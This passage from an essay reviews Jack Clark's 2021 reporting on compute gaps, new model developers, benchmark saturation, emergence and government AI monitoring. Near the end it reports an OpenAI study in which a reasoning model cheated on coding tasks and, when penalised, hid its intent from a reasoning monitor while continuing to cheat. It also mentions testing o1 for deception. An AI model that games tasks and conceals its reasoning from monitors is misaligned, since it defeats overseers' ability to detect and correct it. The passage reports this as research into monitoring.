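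Whittaker objected on Twitter that widening access to these resources could also increase "the power of the few companies that gatekeep" them. If a government rents computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft for academics, the company gains another large customer. Clark did not raise this objection in his item.

Progress was slow. A government task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years in its January 2023 report, and the National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot a year later. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reported that at the end of 2024 companies still had more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities, and that no university could build a system to match industry's best. Klyman and his colleagues were writing for the Stanford institute that had hosted the 2021 workshop, and they too wanted more public investment,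 but the gap is so large that their stake in the finding hardly matters.

### The new builders

While universities fell behind, the number of companies building large models was growing quickly, and Clark reported on many of them.

The most unusual of the new systems was ERNIE 3.0, the Baidu model that topped SuperGLUE. Its database of facts was a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). During part of the training, Baidu's program paired a triple with an encyclopedia sentence about the same two things, then hid either the relation or some words in the sentence. The model had to work out a hidden relation from the sentence, and it could use the triple to help fill in hidden words. Baidu's researchers hoped that with millions of such pairs the model would learn to connect facts with the many ways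 people write about them.

The rest of the training was more conventional and used four terabytes of Chinese text. Baidu built the model as one large shared network with two smaller ones attached. One of the smaller networks was for understanding text and used the words on both sides of a gap. The other was for writing and used only the words that came before. The SuperGLUE result came from a separate English version.

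Clark suggested that combining learned and hand-organised knowledge had produced more than the sum of its parts. A top score can't show this unless the model is compared with a version trained without the graph, and he cited no such comparison. He also wrote that Tsinghua University and Huawei had built the first ERNIE, but theirs was a different model with the same name. Baidu's series began with its own ERNIE in 2019. He was right on the larger point that a Chinese company had set the record on a test designed elsewhere.

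WeChat, Tencent's Chinese messaging and payments app, provided more evidence. In issue 262 Clark reported that its researchers had the best systems in a 2021 news-translation competition for English to Chinese, English to Japanese and Japanese to English. He credited much of their success to artificial training data. Some of this data came from back-translation, in which a program translates real sentences from the target language into the source language to create more sentence pairs for training. The researchers also used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Clark noted that Google and Microsoft had defined the state of the art in translation a few years earlier.

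Outside China, Naver's HyperCLOVA worked in Korean. AI21 Labs gave Jurassic-1-Jumbo fewer but wider layers than GPT-3. The company expected this design to generate text more efficiently, because a network has to run its layers one after another, but a processor can do much of the work within a layer at the same time. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had €23 million and planned to build "Europe's largest, sovereign AI language models", but it had no large model yet.

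| Developer | Country | System | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Huawei | China | PanGu | about 200 billion |
| Naver | South Korea | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion announced; 82 billion in the research paper |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 178 billion |
| Baidu | China | ERNIE 3.0 | 10 billion |
| WeChat | China | Translation systems | Clark gave no figure |
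| Aleph Alpha | Germany | Luminous (2022) | up to 70 billion |
| Stanford | US | Mistral's GPT-2 models | 0.12 and 0.36 billion |

A model's size was already a poor guide to its quality. ERNIE 3.0 led the English benchmark with about a seventeenth as many parameters as GPT-3, although Baidu had fine-tuned it for the tests, while OpenAI had only given GPT-3 examples in the prompt.

### Concentrated and multi-polar

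Three weeks before he wrote about "power asymmetries", Clark had announced an era of "multi-polar AI". "Multi-polar" refers to the number of independent developers. By August 2021 Clark counted four with models of GPT-3's size, each in a different country, while a year earlier there had been only OpenAI. Power could still be concentrated, because few of the people who wanted to build such a model could do it. Going from one developer to four made almost no difference to a university department, since GPT-3 had reportedly cost $12 million to train.

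Both were true in 2021, and Clark's idea of industrialisation helps explain why. In issue 262 he had written that AI would become cheaper and more widely available as it moved from craft to standard process. A week later he presented industrialisation as the source of unequal power. Standard tools make any given model cheaper to reproduce, but they also make it safer to spend heavily on the next one, because the developer has a better idea of what the money will buy. Clark told The Economist in 2022 that AI models had gone from "speculative and artisanal" to "predictable to develop". Others were less sure that the methods would spread. In March 2023 the Stanford computer scientist Chris Ré, who co-wrote the 2021 report, still worried in *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?* that the sheer number of details might restrict foundation models to a few groups.

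By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Stanford researchers had expected start-ups to struggle to compete, and they were wrong about at least the two most successful, Anthropic and OpenAI. They were right about the barrier to entry, however. Aleph Alpha, the "nationalistic" newcomer that had prompted Clark's remark about multi-polarity, moved away from competing on large language models in 2024.

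The bigger change since 2021 is in the models people can download. GPT-J fell well short of the full GPT-3. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap depends on the task, and Epoch AI (October 2026) put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading companies have built but not released.

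This makes the field much more multi-polar for users than it was in 2021. It helps would-be builders less, because someone with Kimi's parameters can adapt the model but still can't afford to train its successor. The pony fans were in the same position with GPT-J, though it was a far weaker model.

Governments now disagree about how independent the Chinese developers are. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. One of the six was Moonshot, which makes Kimi. WeChat's researchers had used distillation in 2021 as one of several techniques to improve a translation system. The agencies now allege that the companies collected answers in bulk from their American rivals' models and trained on them, which would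 save some of the cost of working out how to produce such answers themselves.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and it isn't illegal in itself. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters (November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The official's view implies that the Chinese laboratories would probably fall further behind if American companies managed to cut off access. But Baidu and WeChat were already winning international comparisons in 2021, which counts against the strongest version of the official's view.

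Anthropic is a party to this dispute. Its terms, like OpenAI's, restrict customers from using its models' outputs to build competing ones. In 2021 Clark wanted more organisations to be able to build these models, and five years later his own company's terms ruled out one of the cheaper ways to do so. A company has obvious reasons for such a rule, though, and Clark never argued that developers should give their work to competitors.

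## Measuring AI systems, and why governments should do it

Baidu's claim to have caught up with American laboratories in 2021 depended on SuperGLUE, a benchmark that was already nearly saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems' scores are so close together near the top that they no longer show which system is better. Clark returned to this problem throughout the summer, and in issue 262 he called evaluation one of the most important areas of AI because new systems "rapidly saturate existing evaluation schemes".

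### SuperGLUE, KLUE and saturation

SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, an earlier set of English-language tasks on which programs overtook the human score in little more than a year. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) picked eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and the best programs could not. One task is to decide whether "board" has the same meaning in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". The overall score is the unweighted average of the eight task scores. People scored 89.8 and the best BERT-based system scored 71.5, a gap that Wang and colleagues expected to be hard to close.

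Microsoft's DeBERTa closed it within twenty months. *DeBERTa* (2020) gives the scores as of 29 December 2020 (where a task has two scores, the table shows their average):

| Task | What it asks | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 100 | 96.8 |
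| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer about a paragraph | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Say whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Say whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| WSC | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 89.9 |

People were still ahead on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's lead came from MultiRC, and without that task people would have scored higher, 93.1 to 91.9. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) divided each of DeBERTa's scores by the human score and found that DeBERTa reached about 99% of human level on all three kinds of average it used. That calculation included two diagnostic tests that the official score leaves out, and DeBERTa did badly on both.

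Clark knew that SuperGLUE was becoming less useful as a benchmark. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which he co-wrote, pointed out that beating the human average did not mean beating people at every task, and suggested that SuperGLUE might need replacing. ERNIE 3.0 took the record that July with a score of 90.6, only 0.3 points above DeBERTa's best score from January. Clark's view that Chinese laboratories were no longer just fast followers turned out to be right, but such a small gain was weak evidence for it.

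English tests are also a poor measure of how well models handle other languages. In issue 262 Clark covered *KLUE*, a Korean counterpart to GLUE. Park, Han and colleagues (2021) wrote its eight tasks from scratch because translation introduces errors and translated tests often miss what is particular to a society. Korean also attaches grammatical endings to nouns, so a program looking for names has to work out where each name stops. KLUE therefore scores name-finding by the character as well as by the whole name. The researchers found that models built for Korean generally beat multilingual ones.

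HumanEval, the set of programming problems that OpenAI published with Codex, lasted longer than SuperGLUE. The best HumanEval score listed in *Web-Bench* (2025) is 99.4%. *Vibe Coding* (2026) says the test was saturated in 2024–2025 and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems. Scores on SWE-bench, a harder test in which models repair real open-source software, started at about 2% in October 2023. About thirty months later, the top score on a cleaned-up version was 95%.

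Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They take the gap between the best model's score (*s*₁) and the fifth-best's (*s*₅), and divide it by SE, an estimate of how much that gap could vary by chance:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%. On a test with 164 problems, like HumanEval, the index would be 0.91, which counts as very high. With 10,000 problems, it would be 0.48.

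Larger benchmarks held up better in the study, though the formula guarantees some of that. Hiding the test questions made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks hid them, so that evidence is weak.

### Google's code model and the dispute over sudden jumps

In issue 263 Clark covered a new programming benchmark from Google and the 137-billion-parameter model that Google had tested on it. Clark called it a code model, but *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes a general language model trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, with no code except what those web pages contained.

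The benchmark, MBPP, has 974 short problems. Google asked crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write a brief description, a working solution and three test cases for each. Half the solutions are five lines or shorter. The researchers set aside 500 problems for testing, put a few worked examples in the prompt, and had the model write 80 programs per problem. A problem counted as solved if any of the 80 passed all three tests. The largest model solved 59.6% by that generous standard, and fine-tuning on only 374 problems added about ten percentage points for most model sizes.

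Some of the failures were due to ambiguous problems in the benchmark. On 100 problems that appeared in both the original set and a set edited to remove ambiguity, the success rate rose from 63% on the original versions to 79% on the edited ones. Advice from a person over four turns of conversation also raised the success rate, from 30% to 65%. But even the largest models generally couldn't predict what a program would output for a given input.

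Clark was most struck by a graph of performance against model size. Progress looked less smooth when the model had only examples in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned. Clark concluded that "new capabilities emerge in a kind of janky, sudden manner", which he found potentially worrying. The Stanford report on foundation models made emergence one of its main themes that same month.

In the paper's main result, the share of problems solved rose much more smoothly. It grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For the same models and programs, progress was less predictable when measured by the share of all sampled programs that worked.

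Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made a general argument of this kind in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a whole ten-token answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the score from 0.1% to 11%, and raising *p* to 0.95 increases the score to 60%. The model improves steadily, but an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement looked much smoother.

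Jason Wei, a researcher who had helped to popularise the idea of emergent abilities, replied that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and only then improved. This was true even with scores that change gradually.

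A weaker version of Clark's remark holds up. One graph of a few models couldn't show that abilities arrive suddenly, but a program that fails its tests is no use to a programmer, even if it is nearly right. Anyone watching for dangerous abilities should also track a finer-grained score, which may show progress while the pass rate is still close to zero.

### DeepMind and the toxicity score

In issue 266 Clark covered *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind study in which a score went wrong for a different reason. The researchers tried to stop a model producing abusive text by removing toxic pages from its training data, filtering its outputs, and steering its internal calculations away from toxic wording as it wrote. They measured the results with Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity.

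The scores fell, especially when the researchers combined methods. But after strong filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false positives, according to people who read them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 200 are toxic, and the scoring tool flags 90% of the toxic texts and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 180 toxic texts and 40 harmless ones, so about 18% of its flags are wrong. Now suppose a filter removes 190 of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones. The tool flags nine of the ten remaining toxic texts and the same 40 harmless ones, so about 82% of its flags are wrong, even though it still flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones.

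A developer who keeps trying to lower the score from there will mostly remove harmless text. The methods were also "prone to overfilter texts related to marginalized groups", as Clark quoted from the paper. Words for such groups appear often in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse.

Perspective also wasn't designed for language models. According to Slashdot's *Google's Jigsaw Was Fighting Toxic Speech With AI*, which summarises a *Fast Company* article, Google built it to flag comments written by people. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all used it on language models, and its makers acknowledge problems with it. Clark praised DeepMind for publishing the difficulties.

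### The case for government monitoring

Clark thought governments were badly placed to measure AI systems. In issue 257 he covered a framework from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The GAO tells agencies that use AI to check how they govern the system, how well it performs, what data goes into it, and whether it keeps working as intended. The last check, monitoring, matters most when an agency wants to use a system for a new purpose. The GAO listed three obstacles: agencies lack experts, they often can't tell how a system reaches its decisions, and they buy systems from companies that don't disclose important details.

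The same issue covered Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's critique of the draft EU AI Act. Clark shared their doubts about enforcement staff. The two also objected that companies wouldn't have to publish much of what they found when assessing their own systems, and would follow technical standards written by private bodies, which civil society groups struggle to influence. They added that the Act might make it harder for a country to demand checks on systems outside the high-risk category. Clark's remedy was for governments to learn to measure AI themselves.

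Clark and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, set out how governments could do that in a paper he announced in issue 265. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) starts from the observation that AI kept surprising governments, for example through the spread of facial recognition and deepfakes. Researchers had published work on these technologies for years before companies deployed them widely, so a government that had been paying attention could have prepared. AI research also steadily produces papers, test scores and datasets, which nobody in government was systematically collecting. Economic policy relies on regular inflation figures, and Whittlestone and Clark thought AI policy needed something similar.

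Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time. Their main example was Gender Shades, a 2018 project in which two researchers found that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its product. The following year the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Gender Shades and the NIST tests were occasional audits, but companies update their products constantly, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to keep testing.

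They also wanted governments to track research before it became a product, by counting papers, following benchmark scores and estimating how much compute developers used. If tools for cyberattack were improving faster than tools for defence, a government could fund more defensive work. Governments could also create tests where no good ones existed, such as in robotics. Amazon had run an annual contest for robots that pick items off shelves but dropped it after 2017, apparently because progress was too slow.

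Governments would set the goals and own the core data and tools, while universities and companies could do some of the work under contract. Whittlestone and Clark argued that regulators could then check whether products comply with the law and publish rankings that reward safer or fairer ones. Ministers could compare their country's research with others' and see where to spend money. Tracking compute would give early warning of powerful language models, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects for officials who had a specific question, because the most likely failure was that nobody would use a measurement office's findings.

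The recommendation to use SuperGLUE to monitor progress in language was already out of date, because DeBERTa had passed the benchmark's human score eight months earlier.

### What governments built

Britain came closest to building what Whittlestone and Clark had asked for. In November 2023 it launched the AI Safety Institute, which hired technical staff to test models and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. They had thanked the investor Matt Clifford for comments on their paper and discussed it on his podcast, and Clifford later helped to organise the summit at which Britain launched the institute. The paper may have had some influence, but by then ChatGPT had given governments plenty of other reasons to act.

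The United States put its own institute inside NIST, whose facial recognition tests Whittlestone and Clark had cited as an example to follow. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That September the center published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, which is close to the comparison between countries that Whittlestone and Clark had wanted.

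The British and American institutes got more access than the paper had proposed. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should test what an ordinary customer could buy and not seek companies' internal secrets. In 2024 both tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release. Companies have mostly given them access voluntarily. But the institutes have focused mainly on dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and have done less of the routine tracking of bias, jobs and research funding that takes up much of the paper.

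The EU relied more on law. Its AI Office, set up in 2024, had more than 125 staff by 2025, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models. National enforcement went worse, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline to even name the authorities responsible. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Clark had been right to worry about staffing and standards, although he had expected companies to capture the standards process, not that the standards would be late.

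Five years after the paper, *The Closing Window* (2026) still urged governments to make developers report their models' abilities, their safety incidents and their stocks of AI hardware. It warned that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. The reporting it proposed goes well beyond testing models that customers can buy.

Private evaluators have done some of the work. METR, a non-profit, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 for deceptive behaviour before its release in 2024.

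In their 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments didn't act, companies would fund measurement that served their own commercial interests. METR doesn't fit that description well, because it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it relies on those companies for early access to their models, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to own the core tools.

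Models may also become harder to check. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it sometimes cheated, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When they penalised it for writing this, it learned to leave its intentions out and kept cheating. Training can therefore spoil a measurement that used to work, a different problem from the lack of money and attention to which Whittlestone and Clark largely attributed the shortage of good measurements in 2021.

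### The charge of regulatory capture

Clark has also faced the objection that he would gain from the rules he was helping to shape. In October 2025 he published an essay on his optimism and fear about AI, in which he urged the public to make companies like his share more data about AI's effects. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

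The worry is reasonable in general. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than small ones, and rules that reward safety work would favour a company that markets itself on safety. Clark replied that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, and that the company wanted a single federal standard. Anthropic also pointed to the California safety law it had supported, whose heaviest requirements apply only to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That threshold largely answers the complaint about start-ups, but regulation could still give Anthropic an advantage over rivals of its own size.

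The 2021 paper is poor evidence for Sacks's charge. It proposed no licences or new duties for companies, and it warned that without active government involvement, industry could capture the standards and "mark their own work". It also asked governments to hire people who could check companies' claims, which a company that wanted a weak regulator would be unlikely to request.
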